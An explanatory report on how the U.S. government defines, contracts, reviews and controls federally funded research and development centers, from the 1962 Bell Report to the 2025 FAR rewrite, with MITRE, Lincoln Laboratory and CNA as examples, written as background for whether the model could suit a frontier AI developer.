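# How the U.S. government controls its federally funded research and development centers, and whether the model suits frontier AI

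## What a federally funded research and development center is

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research organization that a university, nonprofit or company runs for the U.S. government, almost entirely with government money. Examples include Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs; the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds NASA's planetary probes; and several divisions of RAND, a policy think tank. A federal agency decides what the center is for, and the operator hires the staff and manages the work. This arrangement is a possible template for bringing a frontier AI developer (a builder of the most capable general-purpose AI models) under government control, but whether it would suit one depends on details that are little known outside federal contracting.

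The agency that sponsors a center funds it, oversees it and is accountable for it. The private body that runs the center is called the operator, or parent. The center itself amounts to a contract and a staff. Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs federal purchasing, contains the rules for these centers. Under the rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, a center is either an autonomous organization or an "identifiable separate operating unit" of its parent. A written sponsoring agreement, lasting at most five years at a time, ties the center to the agency. MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* points out that agencies set up centers under the same general authority that lets them buy goods and services. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs six of the centers, so its account is an insider's. At the Energy Department's laboratories, the operating contract also serves as the sponsoring agreement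 under a standard clause in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024).

An agency normally has to invite competing bids before it buys research, but a 1984 law lets it give work to an FFRDC without competition. A center also gets more access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary information, than an ordinary contractor would. In return, it accepts several controls. The sponsoring agreement fixes its purpose and limits. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review the center's performance and whether it is still needed. The center may not compete with other organizations for federal contracts, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. It must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other interests that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage, and it must disclose its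 affairs to the sponsor. The sponsor decides whether to pay the operator any fee above its costs. At the Defense Department, Congress also caps the staff time that centers may spend on the department's work each year.

The controls make it easier to trust centers with this access. Centers often help an agency decide what to buy and from whom. MITRE's primer gives the example of advising the board that picks the winner of a contract, which can mean reading rival companies' confidential proposals. An adviser would be hard to trust with those proposals if it could then bid against the companies or sold a rival product.

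### Size and kinds

In February 2026, 12 federal agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 centers, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a background report from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. Centers performed 5% of federally funded research and development (R&D) in fiscal year 1953 and 17% in 2024.

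In fiscal year 2025 the centers spent $31.8 billion on R&D, 0.3% more than the year before but about 2.4% less after inflation. The federal government supplied 98.4% of the money and businesses less than 1%. These figures come from *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an office of the National Science Foundation that surveys every center each year.

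These totals are less precise than they look, because each center decides what to report. Idaho National Laboratory sent no figures for 2025, so NCSES estimated them. The year before, the laboratory had begun to count nearly all its work as R&D, which contributed to a $964 million jump in its reported spending. Comparisons over many years are even less reliable. NCSES's *FFRDC Research and Development Survey* (2026) explains that the Aerospace Corporation's center used to report only its internal research projects, and that correcting the figures for 2010 to 2013 added more than $800 million a year.

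The government sorts centers into three activity types, a scheme that the Defense Department devised and the National Science Foundation adopted:

- An *R&D laboratory* develops and prototypes new technology and passes it on to industry. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology operates for NASA, belongs here with 25 others.
- A *study and analysis center* gives an agency independent analysis for its policy and strategy. RAND's Project Air Force is one of ten.
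- A *systems engineering and integration center* helps an agency specify a complicated system, choose between designs and test whether the result works. There are five, among them the Aerospace Corporation's center.

The types differ widely in spending. The laboratories accounted for about 87% of all the centers' spending in 2025, the five systems engineering centers for about 10% and the ten study centers for under 3%, based on the center-by-center figures in NCSES's *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. The same part of the FAR governs both Sandia National Laboratories, which spent $4.7 billion, and the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, which advises the nuclear regulator and spent $5.3 million.

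### MITRE, Aerospace and Lincoln Laboratory

Three Defense Department centers illustrate the controls especially well. They are similar in size, and each gets more than 99% of its R&D money from the federal government, but quite different organizations run them. The spending figures come from NCSES and cover fiscal year 2025.

| Center | Operator | Sponsor | Type | R&D spending | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
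| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE, a nonprofit | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Systems engineering and integration | $1,504.1 million | 99.3% |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | R&D laboratory | $1,504.1 million | 99.1% |
| Aerospace Federally Funded Research and Development Center | The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit | Department of the Air Force | Systems engineering and integration | $1,386.5 million | 99.2% |

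By its own account, MIT Lincoln Laboratory was founded in 1951 to build the country's first air defense system, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Gallo mistakenly presents it as an example of the centers that grew out of mobilization in the Second World War, with radar as its purpose. Its connection to the war is through an ancestor, MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar for the Allies.

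Lincoln Laboratory's founding also shows how an agency and an operator come together. In December 1950 the Air Force chief of staff wrote to MIT's president, James Killian, to ask the university to set up an air defense laboratory. Killian was reluctant because he felt MIT had already given a great deal to wartime projects, and he asked for a study of whether the country needed such a laboratory. The study endorsed the idea. On July 26, 1951, the Air Force, Army and Navy signed a charter for what was then Project Lincoln, according to the laboratory's 75th-anniversary piece. MIT would manage the project and the Air Force would put up the building.

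Killian also insisted that Project Lincoln be off the Cambridge campus, because he thought that a university owed its research results to the whole academic community and that secret work could not meet that obligation. The project went to a site at Hanscom Field, about where the towns of Bedford, Lexington and Lincoln meet. According to a longer history by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it had more than 300 employees by September 1951 and 1,800 within two more years. The staff worked for MIT on a task that the military had set.

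A center is separate from the organization that operates it. The distinction matters because most of the controls apply only to the center. The ban on competing, for instance, does not cover the operator's other business. One operator may also run several centers. NCSES's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists six run by MITRE: the National Security Engineering Center, one each for the Federal Aviation Administration, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and one that the Internal Revenue Service shares with several other agencies. Together they spent about $2.3 billion on R&D in 2025, two-thirds of it at the National Security Engineering Center. RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, another nonprofit, also run several each.

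The FAR does not require operators to be nonprofits. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, and the four centers that NCSES classes as industry-run account for 37% of all center spending. That label can mislead, because one of the four, Los Alamos, is run by a limited liability company owned by the nonprofit Battelle and two university systems. The Defense Department is stricter and, according to MITRE's primer, accepts only nonprofit operators for its centers.

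### Who owns the site

NCSES describes FFRDCs in general as "government-owned, contractor-operated" centers. That description fits the Energy Department's laboratories, which are federal sites that can change contractors without moving. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, changed operators in 2006 and 2018 and stayed on the same site.

It fits other centers less well. Three RAND centers are "portions of the RAND Corporation", according to the master list, and a group of analysts inside a think tank has little need for a federal site. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* also described centers as government-owned, while Gallo's 2026 edition describes them only as "contractor-operated". The change looks right, because under the early criteria for the category, set in a 1967 memorandum, most or all of a center's facilities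 were expected to be federally owned, but facilities that the government had only paid for under the contract were also acceptable.

The current FAR text contains no ownership test. It requires the sponsoring agreement to settle who owns the capital assets if the relationship ends, which would be unnecessary if the government always owned them. Ownership strongly affects the sponsor's power. A sponsor that owns the buildings and equipment can dismiss an operator and continue with a new one. If the operator holds the offices, computers and employment contracts, a sponsor that ends the agreement keeps only what the agreement assigned to it and has to rebuild the rest elsewhere.

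### What an FFRDC is not

Centers most closely resemble government laboratories such as the Naval Research Laboratory, where the scientists are federal employees. Scientists at Lincoln Laboratory, a center, work for MIT, so many federal restrictions on hiring and pay do not apply to them. This freedom was a large part of the original case for centers, but how much of it remains is disputed. Each Energy Department laboratory has a field office of agency employees next door. In a 2013 report that Gallo quotes, three think tanks of differing politics complained that a growing chain of command at the department approved and double-checked decisions that belonged to research teams and laboratory managers. On the other hand, Gallo notes that Senate investigators in 1992 found the government's cost and audit controls over centers inadequate and inconsistent.

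A center has a standing relationship with its sponsor, whereas an ordinary contractor bids for its work, usually for a defined task. The contractor can sell the government whatever it makes, but a center does not market or manufacture the systems that its sponsor buys. The FAR forbids centers to do quantity production unless legislation allows it. This separation lets centers do work closely tied to government decisions. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office reserves some functions for federal employees but allows centers to do work "closely associated" with them, such as helping to prepare budgets or judge a contractor's performance.

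The contrast with contractors is also the weakest part of the definition. The FAR allows an FFRDC only where existing government or contractor resources cannot meet a long-term need as effectively, and industry disputes that the centers still pass this test. The Professional Services Council, a trade association whose members would gain the work, argues that private companies now do systems engineering as well as the centers do, and that a 2009 law has produced a good number of firms without conflicts of interest. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Defense Department, partly agreed in 2016. It found that for-profit firms could supply most of the technical services that once came only from FFRDCs, but that there were often still sound reasons to use a center, including access to confidential competitive information and the avoidance of conflicts. Neither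 body made the same case against the big laboratories. The Professional Services Council grants that these have specialized facilities that neither the government nor its for-profit contractors can match.

Like FFRDCs, University Affiliated Research Centers (UARCs) have a long-term tie to a sponsor, receive work without competition and see sensitive information. Parts of the Defense Department sponsor all 15 of them. According to Gallo, a UARC, unlike an FFRDC, must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for public and private research contracts. Oversight is also looser, because the military service or agency that sponsors a UARC supervises it, whereas at the department's FFRDCs the primary sponsor must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract. No federal statute defines UARCs, so the department defines them in its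 own policies. One department guide requires every UARC contract to fit the core competencies that the department has approved for that center.

UARCs receive much less federal money than FFRDCs, and it is very unevenly spread. Federal agencies committed $2.18 billion to UARCs in fiscal year 2024, of which $1.29 billion went to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*. The laboratory's lead sponsor, the Navy, and its main contract limit its freedom to compete (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). A university can hold both kinds of center, as MIT does with Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC, and the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, an Army-sponsored UARC. An organization can also change category, as the Applied Physics Laboratory did when it went from FFRDC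 to UARC, according to MITRE.

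## How the category was defined, from the 1962 Bell Report to the acquisition rules

The government relied on centers of this kind for about 25 years before it defined them. During the Second World War the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency in charge of weapons research, hired universities and companies to run laboratories that the government owned. The Atomic Energy Commission later took over the atomic laboratories and added others on the same pattern. RAND began soon after the war as a source of analysis for the Air Force, and by the early 1960s nonprofit corporations such as MITRE and Aerospace were giving the military engineering advice on large systems. Each agency wrote contracts to suit its own needs. *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers* (1995), a study by the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Defense Department,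 reports that only one of the department's centers started out as an FFRDC and the rest were added to the category later.

### The Bell Report of 1962

Federal spending on research and development grew from about $100 million a year before World War II to an expected $12.4 billion in fiscal year 1963, and about 80% of the money went to outside organizations. In July 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the practice. He wanted to know how far agencies should rely on contractors, what contracting had done to the government's own laboratories, and whether agencies were using contracts to get around limits on what they could do directly. The result was the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report. Bell's group drew on congressional hearings, questionnaires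 from 10 agencies and 71 field installations, universities and contractors, and interviews at 28 sites.

The group had a stake in the contracting it reviewed. Its members included Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and NASA's administrator, James Webb. The Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which all took part, expected to spend $10.9 billion of the $12.4 billion. The group assumed that the partnership with private institutions should continue, and it set aside the question of whether a corporation that got all its income from the government was public or private. Its general endorsement of contracting is therefore weaker evidence than its admission of faults in its own agencies' practice.

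The most serious of these faults was the damage to the government's own laboratories. Contractors offered scientists better pay and facilities and often got the more interesting assignments, while government laboratories were left with routine work. Government scientists also had to spend time evaluating contractors' work and training their junior staff. A contractor's scientist could often take an idea straight to senior officials, while a government scientist had to go through official channels. Bell's group added that contracting had given agencies a way to avoid fixing problems in their own operations.

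Losing in-house expertise weakens an agency's control as well as its morale, because an agency that cannot judge technical work cannot really direct it. Bell's group wanted enough competence inside the government to keep outside advice from becoming "de facto technical decisionmaking". It also conceded that agencies had little idea how to tell whether they were getting good research for their money. Where they lacked technical criteria, they tended to check instead whether a contractor had followed administrative and financial procedures.

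The report was clear that officials must keep certain functions but vague about where those functions ended. Full-time officials answerable to the President and Congress had to decide what work to do, when, by whom and at what cost, and they had to be able to supervise and evaluate it. The group found that the government, and the Defense Department in particular, had come "dangerously close" to letting contractors' employees exercise management functions, though it believed that agencies were already correcting this. It also warned that a series of contracts, each justified on its own, could together weaken an agency's ability to manage its programs.

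Officials have since moved this line. Bell's group thought that work closely tied to managerial decisions, such as support for choosing contractors, would probably need government staff and would go less well under contract. By 1995 the Defense Science Board listed this kind of work among the proper tasks of a center. Officials still made the final choice of contractor and approved budgets, but centers could do the analysis behind those decisions. The government has therefore had to rely more on conflict-of-interest rules.

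Those rules barely existed in 1962. Bell's group noted that most people already thought it improper for a company to advise an agency on a weapons system and then seek the contract to develop or build it. The group argued that nonprofits could have the same conflict, since their managers have a strong interest in keeping the institution going. It also worried about interlocking boards, since a director of an organization that advised the government might also sit on the board of one that hoped to sell to it. The conflict-of-interest laws did not cover such directors unless they were also government consultants.

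The group found no consensus on whether a center should have other customers, and its tentative answer depended on the type of work. It thought policy research organizations such as RAND should be free to serve many clients, because too close control by one agency could limit their objectivity. It considered systems engineering organizations such as Aerospace useful, at least for the time being, as agents of a single client. The later government-wide rules did not adopt this distinction and left each sponsor to decide whether its center could take outside work.

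The group pressed hardest on pay. Officials in charge of large research programs often earned much less than the contractors' employees who carried out parts of them, and for at least ten years the government had failed to attract its share of the best science graduates, experienced weapons engineers and laboratory directors. The group proposed that government officials and contractors' employees both receive pay comparable to private pay for similar work. Agencies would reimburse contractors' salaries up to that level wherever competition did not hold costs down, and an official reporting directly to the agency's head would personally approve salaries above a threshold such as $25,000. Kennedy (1962) urged Congress to act in that session to apply the same principle to federal employees.

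The group also outlined an alternative to the contractor-run center, called a government institute. Congress would authorize each institute as a separate corporation under a cabinet officer or agency head. A board of regents would manage it, and it would have its own merit system, pay scale and power to acquire property. This was meant to give the institute the flexibility of a nonprofit corporation while keeping it inside the government. The group called the idea promising and recommended further study, but the rules that followed were all written for the contract model.

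A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962) reviewed the Bell Report that summer, along with other studies of the government's laboratories, and agreed with most of its conclusions. In May and June 1963 the House Committee on Government Operations (1963) held hearings on how the Defense Department and NASA had responded to the report's recommendations. But the report did not define the centers or identify which organizations qualified.

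### A name and a list, 1967

The definition came in a memorandum of November 1, 1967, from the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, a body that coordinated science policy across agencies. The memorandum changed the name "Federal Contract Research Centers" to "federally funded research and development centers" and set out criteria for membership. According to Gallo, a center had to:

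- conduct or manage research and development, under the direction of the federal government;
- be separately incorporated or form a separate unit within its parent;
- receive at least 70% of its funding from the government, typically from one agency;
- have a long-term relationship with that agency, of about five years or more;
- work mainly in facilities that the government owned or had funded under the contract;
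- have an average annual budget of at least $500,000.

Agencies had built up a varied collection of contract organizations, and nobody could count or compare them without a common test. The memorandum also called for a master list, the predecessor of the one the National Science Foundation keeps today.

These criteria described an organization but imposed few requirements on it. They did not require an agency to check whether it still needed a center, or stop a center from bidding against companies while it held privileged information. Conflicts of interest did not affect whether a center qualified. The Defense Department decided during this period that it no longer needed some centers, and the total had reached 15 by 1995, but the memorandum gave it no procedure for making such decisions.

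### Obligations for centers and sponsors, 1984

The pressure for a procedure came from the Commission on Government Procurement, which reviewed federal purchasing as a whole. In 1972 it recommended that agencies keep the option of using FFRDCs for needs that other organizations could not meet effectively. It wanted agency heads to approve any new center, periodically review whether existing ones were still needed, and consider how sponsorship would eventually end.

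Twelve years passed before the executive branch acted on this. On April 4, 1984, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), the procurement office within the White House budget office, issued Policy Letter 84-1 to the heads of all departments. The letter replaced the 1967 memorandum. Five agencies then sponsored 34 centers, at a cost of more than $4 billion a year. The Defense Science Board reprinted the letter in full, and its main provisions were these:

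- *Founding a center.* The sponsor had to establish that existing sources could not effectively meet the need, and to publish at least three notices of its plans over 90 days. It also had to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the center's work, and controls to keep the costs reasonable.
- *The agreement.* Each center needed written terms on its mission, its outside work and the disposal of its assets.
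- *Competition.* The letter set today's ban on competing for all centers and let sponsors widen it.
- *Outside work.* Other agencies could use a center only if the sponsor allowed it and the work needed the special relationship that an FFRDC has with the government.
- *Review.* The review before each renewal became a requirement. The sponsor had to consider alternatives, and the agency's head made the final decision.
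- *Ending.* A center that its sponsor no longer needed could pass to another agency. Otherwise the sponsor had to phase it out.

Several of these provisions addressed complaints that Bell's group recorded in 1962. The requirement for in-house expertise responded to the worry that outside advisers were making the government's technical decisions. Some critics had accused the nonprofit engineering organizations of intruding on industry's work, and OFPP required a mission statement precise enough to separate a center's work from a contractor's. Bell's group had also proposed that the government have first claim on any resources it had provided to a nonprofit contractor that dissolved. OFPP did not go that far, but it required sponsors to settle in advance who would own which resources.

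The letter also set out the sponsor's obligations. A sponsor had to give its center reasonably continuous support, consistent with the agency's needs. It had to monitor the results of the work directly, but without disrupting the center or creating a "personal services relationship", in which a contractor's staff in effect become the agency's employees. These requirements were meant to keep the agency close enough to avoid the failure that Bell's group described, but not so close that the center lost the independence for which the agency had hired a private organization.

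In 1967, an organization needed a relationship of roughly five years or more to qualify as a center. OFPP's 1984 letter limited agreements to five years, after which any renewal had to be justified. OFPP still encouraged long relationships because it thought that continuity attracted good staff. The letter also dropped the $500,000 minimum budget and excluded organizations engaged mainly in routine testing, production, mapping or distributing information, even if they met the other tests.

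Agencies had until September 30, 1984, to check their agreements with existing centers against the new policy. They had to bring any that fell short into compliance by the next renewal or within five years, whichever came first.

### Into the acquisition rules, 1990

OFPP addresses its policy letters to the heads of agencies, but contracting officers, who sign and administer contracts, work from the FAR. OFPP therefore gave the agencies that maintain the FAR 180 days to add the policy to it. They took nearly six years. Gallo dates the regulation to February 1990, a few months before OFPP's six-year deadline for reviewing the letter.

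The FAR section kept most of the obligations but dropped most of the description of a center. The version that the Defense Science Board reprinted in 1995 contains no 70% funding threshold and no expectation that the government will own or pay for the facilities. Since the change, a center has been an organization that a sponsor designates and that accepts the rules, whatever its share of federal money. Almost all centers would pass the old test easily, but one that took on a lot of private work would no longer fail the definition for that reason alone. Its sponsor would have to set the limits on outside work.

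Congress had meanwhile added a restriction, which the FAR section repeated. Defense Department money could not pay for operating any center that did not exist before June 2, 1986, until the head of the agency had sent Congress a report on the center's purpose and 60 days had passed. OFPP's policy had made the agency's head the final judge of whether a new center was justified, but Congress now gets notice and time to object when a new center would use defense money.

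The 1990 rules gave outsiders no say in the everyday decisions about which work went to a center and which went out to bid, and by the mid-1990s this had become a political problem. A Defense Science Board task force, working at Congress's direction, found high trust in the quality of the centers' work but "significant distrust" of the Defense Department's management and use of them. Companies that felt wronged could not see how the department had made its choices, and the task force heard testimony that abuses had occurred. It thought that the centers' core work needed the special relationship, but that some centers were also doing work that should go out to bid.

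The task force considered whether the Defense Department should drop the FFRDC designation and seek the same closeness through ordinary contracts of up to 15 years, open to competition. The members unanimously rejected this for the laboratories and study centers, where they thought competition carried a high risk. They found the choice harder for Aerospace and MITRE, whose work resembled what companies could do, and agreed to keep them in the category only after "extensive debate." They also recommended that an independent panel from outside the department review how it used its centers. Such a panel would have answered the complaint about secrecy, but the recommendation was advice to the department and did not change the FAR.

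### The 2025 rewrite and the text in force

On April 15, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14275, which directed officials to reduce the FAR to provisions that statutes require or that are "essential to sound procurement". The law firm Wiley explains the process in *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* (2026). The FAR Council, the interagency group that maintains the rules, first posted model text for each FAR part. Agencies were generally expected to adopt the text within 30 days through class deviations, which let them depart from the FAR for a whole category of contracts. Formal rulemaking, with public notice and comment, would follow.

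The July 2025 model text for Part 35 moved the provisions on centers from section 35.017 to a new subpart, 35.4, and put them in plainer language. It kept most of the substance. Few of the controls are based on a statute, so keeping them suggests that the drafters considered them essential. The table below compares five requirements across four versions of the rules.

| Requirement | 1967 memorandum | 1984 policy letter | FAR, 1995 printing | Model text, 2025 |
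|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal share of funding | 70% or more | 70% or more | No threshold | No threshold |
| Five years | Approximate minimum length of the relationship | Maximum term of each agreement | Maximum term of each agreement | Maximum term of each agreement |
| Minimum annual budget | $500,000 | None | None | None |
| Facilities | Most or all federally owned or funded | In general, most or all federally owned or funded | Agreement settles who owns assets at the end | Agreement settles who owns assets at the end |
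| Public notice of a new center | Not among the criteria | At least three notices over 90 days | As another FAR section requires | At least one notice, 90 days ahead |

Two of the smaller changes could matter in practice. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a sponsor need not publish any notice when a law requires the action, so competitors would get no formal chance to comment on a center that Congress had ordered an agency to create. The model text also still lets a sponsor give a center work that falls within its mission or its "special competency", but it no longer defines the second term. The older text defined it as a special or unique capability that a center develops incidentally to its main functions. Without that definition, sponsors have more room to decide what the term covers, and a company that objects has less to cite.

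Rulemaking is still under way. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three planned releases of proposed rules in June 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the government, does not include Part 35 in its list for that round. Part 35 came in the second release, on September 18, 2026, in a proposal that also covers Part 16 on contract types and Part 17 on special contracting methods. Comments are due by October 19. The National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) reports that eight of the twelve planned proposals are out. Another Wiley analysis, *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), notes that the proposals give no date for final rules, but says the short comment period suggests that the council wants to move quickly.

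The text that a contracting officer applies therefore depends on the agency. Section 35.017 remains the codified regulation until a final rule replaces it, and Gallo still cited it in May 2026. But Wiley reports in the same analysis that virtually all agencies have adopted the model texts by deviation, so nearly every sponsor follows subpart 35.4. An agency without a deviation for Part 35 would still follow section 35.017. This will remain the position in December 2026 unless a final rule takes effect first.

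A sponsoring agreement signed in early 2025, before the rewrite, could run until early 2030 on terms based on the old section. Agencies have already issued contracts on the new terms, according to Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* (2026). So for several years, two centers under the same sponsor may have agreements that follow different versions of the FAR, though the differences are mostly in the wording.

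The September proposal could affect centers more through its other parts. The changes to Part 35 that ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) highlights, such as removing language that favored established sources, concern ordinary research contracts. The proposed Part 16 would make fixed-price contracts the default and require contracting officers to justify any other kind, so sponsors that reimburse a center's costs might need to write that justification. The proposed Part 17 would remove a general five-year cap on contract length, which is separate from the five-year limit on sponsoring agreements.

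A provision in the model text for Part 1 of the FAR may matter most for centers. *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* explains that every FAR provision not required by statute would expire after four years unless the FAR Council renewed it. The limit on new centers that use defense money would survive because it comes from Congress. The sponsoring agreement, the comprehensive review and the competition ban come from OFPP's policy letter, so they would apparently expire without renewal. This can happen only if the final version of Part 1 keeps the expiration clause.

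## The sponsoring agreement and the five-year review

Under both versions of the FAR now in use, an agency must justify a center before creating it and again before each renewal of the sponsoring agreement. These decisions are the sponsor's best chances to change a center's mission, look for another operator or give up the center.

### Creating a center

*FAR Overhaul* requires an agency to meet ten conditions to create a center or change an existing center's basic purpose. The agency must verify that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need. Unless a law requires the center, the agency must publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action and ask for comments. The government must have enough expertise available to evaluate the center's work objectively. The agency also needs controls to keep costs reasonable, since there are no competing bids to compare them with. It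 must define the mission clearly enough to distinguish the center's work from work that should go to contractors, and the head of the agency must approve.

Most of the other conditions restate the standing rules on a center's separateness, conflicts of interest, disclosure, production and steady support.

The agency makes all these judgments itself. The last of the ten conditions requires it to notify the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, but not to get that office's consent. The agency also has to invite public comments, but the rules on centers do not require it to answer them.

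The FAR words its test for alternatives in two ways. Its general policy is that a center meets a need that existing resources cannot meet "as effectively". Its condition for creating a center is stricter, because existing sources must be unable to meet the need effectively at all. If a company could do the work well, but not quite as well as a dedicated center, an agency could defend a new center under the policy but would struggle to do so under the condition. The Defense Department's instructions for reviewing existing centers use the comparative wording for alternatives, which favors the center.

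The condition on expertise can be hard to meet because agencies often want a center when they cannot hire enough specialists. An agency in that position is also likely to be short of people who can judge the center's work, a problem that worried David Bell's group in 1962. The FAR sets no minimum number of experts, but at each renewal the agency must find that the founding criteria, including this one, still hold.

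### What the agreement contains

The FAR requires the agreement, or the agency's standing policies, to cover at least five matters:

1. the center's purpose;
2. terms for an orderly end to the relationship, including how to handle liabilities and who owns the capital assets;
3. a way to identify the center's retained earnings (money it has kept as reserves) and a plan for using and disposing of them;
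4. the ban on competing with other organizations for federal contracts;
5. whether the center may do non-sponsor work and, if so, under what procedures and for which kinds of customer.

The rewrite barely changed this list. One difference is that the older wording, in *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, included for-profit organizations among its examples of possible outside customers, while the new text includes nonprofits but not for-profits. Both lists of customers are only examples, so a sponsor could presumably still allow its center to work for companies.

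The five items include no standard for the quality of the work and no terms on data rights or security. An agreement could satisfy the FAR without them, so much depends on what each agency adds in the agreement, the contract or its own policy. The older wording allowed the agreement to be part of a contract, part of another legal instrument or a separate document. The new text's only requirement for its form is that the sponsor label it clearly as a sponsoring agreement.

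### What the Defense Department adds

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.77* (2018, last amended December 2019) is much more demanding. It requires the primary sponsor and the parent organization to sign a stand-alone agreement, which the department then incorporates into the center's contract. Because the parent signs, the department can also limit the parent's other business, which the FAR's competition ban does not cover.

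Each agreement has a "core statement" that defines the center's purpose, mission, core competencies and capabilities, and the center may do only work that fits that statement. The agreement must also deal with conflicts of interest, intellectual property, data rights and the review of work before publication. It bars the center from commercial work.

The instruction also requires supervision between renewals. At least once a year, the primary sponsor must meet with the center and its main customers in the department and assess the technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness of the center's work. If any of these is unsatisfactory, the center must submit a plan to fix it. An office that wants to give work to a center must also justify using it instead of another source. This is a smaller version of the five-year review's test for alternatives, and the department applies it far more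 often. Lincoln Laboratory alone had 636 defense projects in fiscal year 2021.

### The five-year limit

The five-year limit applies to the sponsoring agreement, but the contract under which the center is paid can run longer. *Federal Research Centers* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows this for the ten Defense Department centers. In September 2018 the Air Force awarded the Aerospace Corporation a contract worth about $12 billion, with a one-year base period and nine one-year options. Lincoln Laboratory's April 2015 contract, worth about $8.3 billion, had a five-year base period and an option for five more years. Gallo notes that the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

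The five-year limit exists to force a comprehensive review and does little to shorten sponsors' relationships with their centers. The table lists the five matters the sponsor must examine and the detail the Defense Department requires on each.

| What the sponsor examines | Detail added by the Department of Defense |
|---|---|
| Whether the needs that the center serves still exist, and at what level | Known programs, level of effort and types of task |
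| Alternative sources | The special skills required, the alternatives considered and the reason for rejecting each one |
| How efficiently and effectively the center meets the sponsor's needs, including its objectivity, independence, speed of response, up-to-date expertise and familiarity with the sponsor | Quality and timeliness of work, number and value of projects assessed, customers' evaluations, past performance reviews, and complaints and how the center resolved them |
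| Whether management keeps the operation cost-effective | Accounting and purchasing systems, overhead costs, fees and steps taken to verify cost-effectiveness |
| Whether the center still meets the founding criteria and the agreement complies with the FAR | None |

The rewrite made the review requirements slightly stricter. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the FAR said that a review "should include" these five matters and allowed sponsors to conduct it as part of the budget process. The new text drops both provisions and requires the agency's head to decide based on the results of a review that covers all five.

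The head of the sponsoring agency decides whether to continue or end the sponsorship. The Defense Department delegates this decision to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The primary sponsor, a senior official in the part of the department that sponsors the center, carries out and endorses the review, and the under secretary approves it. The review can lead to a new agreement, a change in the center's core competencies, a competition to operate the center, a transfer to another sponsor or closure.

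This second check is weaker for three of the ten centers, because the under secretary's own office both conducts and approves their reviews. The primary sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute is an official in that office.

### The Navy's 2021 review of the Center for Naval Analyses

The Center for Naval Analyses, run by the nonprofit CNA Corporation, provides the Navy with long-term analysis on subjects such as operations, strategy and purchasing. In fiscal year 2021, the Defense Department committed $95.6 million to 221 projects at the center. GAO's account of the center's 2021 review describes in unusual detail how a sponsor looks for alternatives.

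The Navy hired an outside company to search for possible suppliers. The company started with 1,645 and narrowed them to 21 for closer study by looking for a record of success with similar requirements, past performance in similar research, and qualified staff in at least one relevant field. The Navy concluded that all 21 had the necessary skills and experience in their own areas, but that only the Center for Naval Analyses had all the competencies in one organization.

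The Navy also had a contractor evaluate the center's performance. The contractor reviewed the feedback forms that customers filled in at the end of each project, interviewed some customers in person, and asked other senior officials who knew the center's work for their views. It found a growing need for the center's help with information technology.

In December 2021 the Navy awarded the CNA Corporation a new contract without competition. It is worth about $1.2 billion, and with all its options it would run until the end of 2031. The review and the award were in the same year, so the Navy would have had only months to act if the review had not supported renewal. The review's main visible results were the center's renewal and better information about what its customers wanted. In 2020, before the review, the Navy had set up a program office to centralize its oversight of the center.

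The Navy's reasoning depends on what counts as an alternative. If a rival has to match everything the center does, almost no organization will qualify, because the center has spent decades building its range of skills to suit the Navy. If the Navy could divide the work among several suppliers, its search suggests that it had 21 to choose from. One argument for keeping the work together is that a single organization that knows the whole Navy can move staff quickly between subjects and notice connections that separate contractors would miss. But GAO's account does not show the Navy weighing these benefits against the cost and convenience of dividing the work, a comparison that would have been a harder test for the center.

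Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor reasoned the same way after a different kind of search. It convened a panel of independent technical experts, who looked among companies, universities, other laboratories and other FFRDCs for any that could carry out Lincoln's research program equally well. The sponsor concluded that no other organization had capabilities as comprehensive as Lincoln's.

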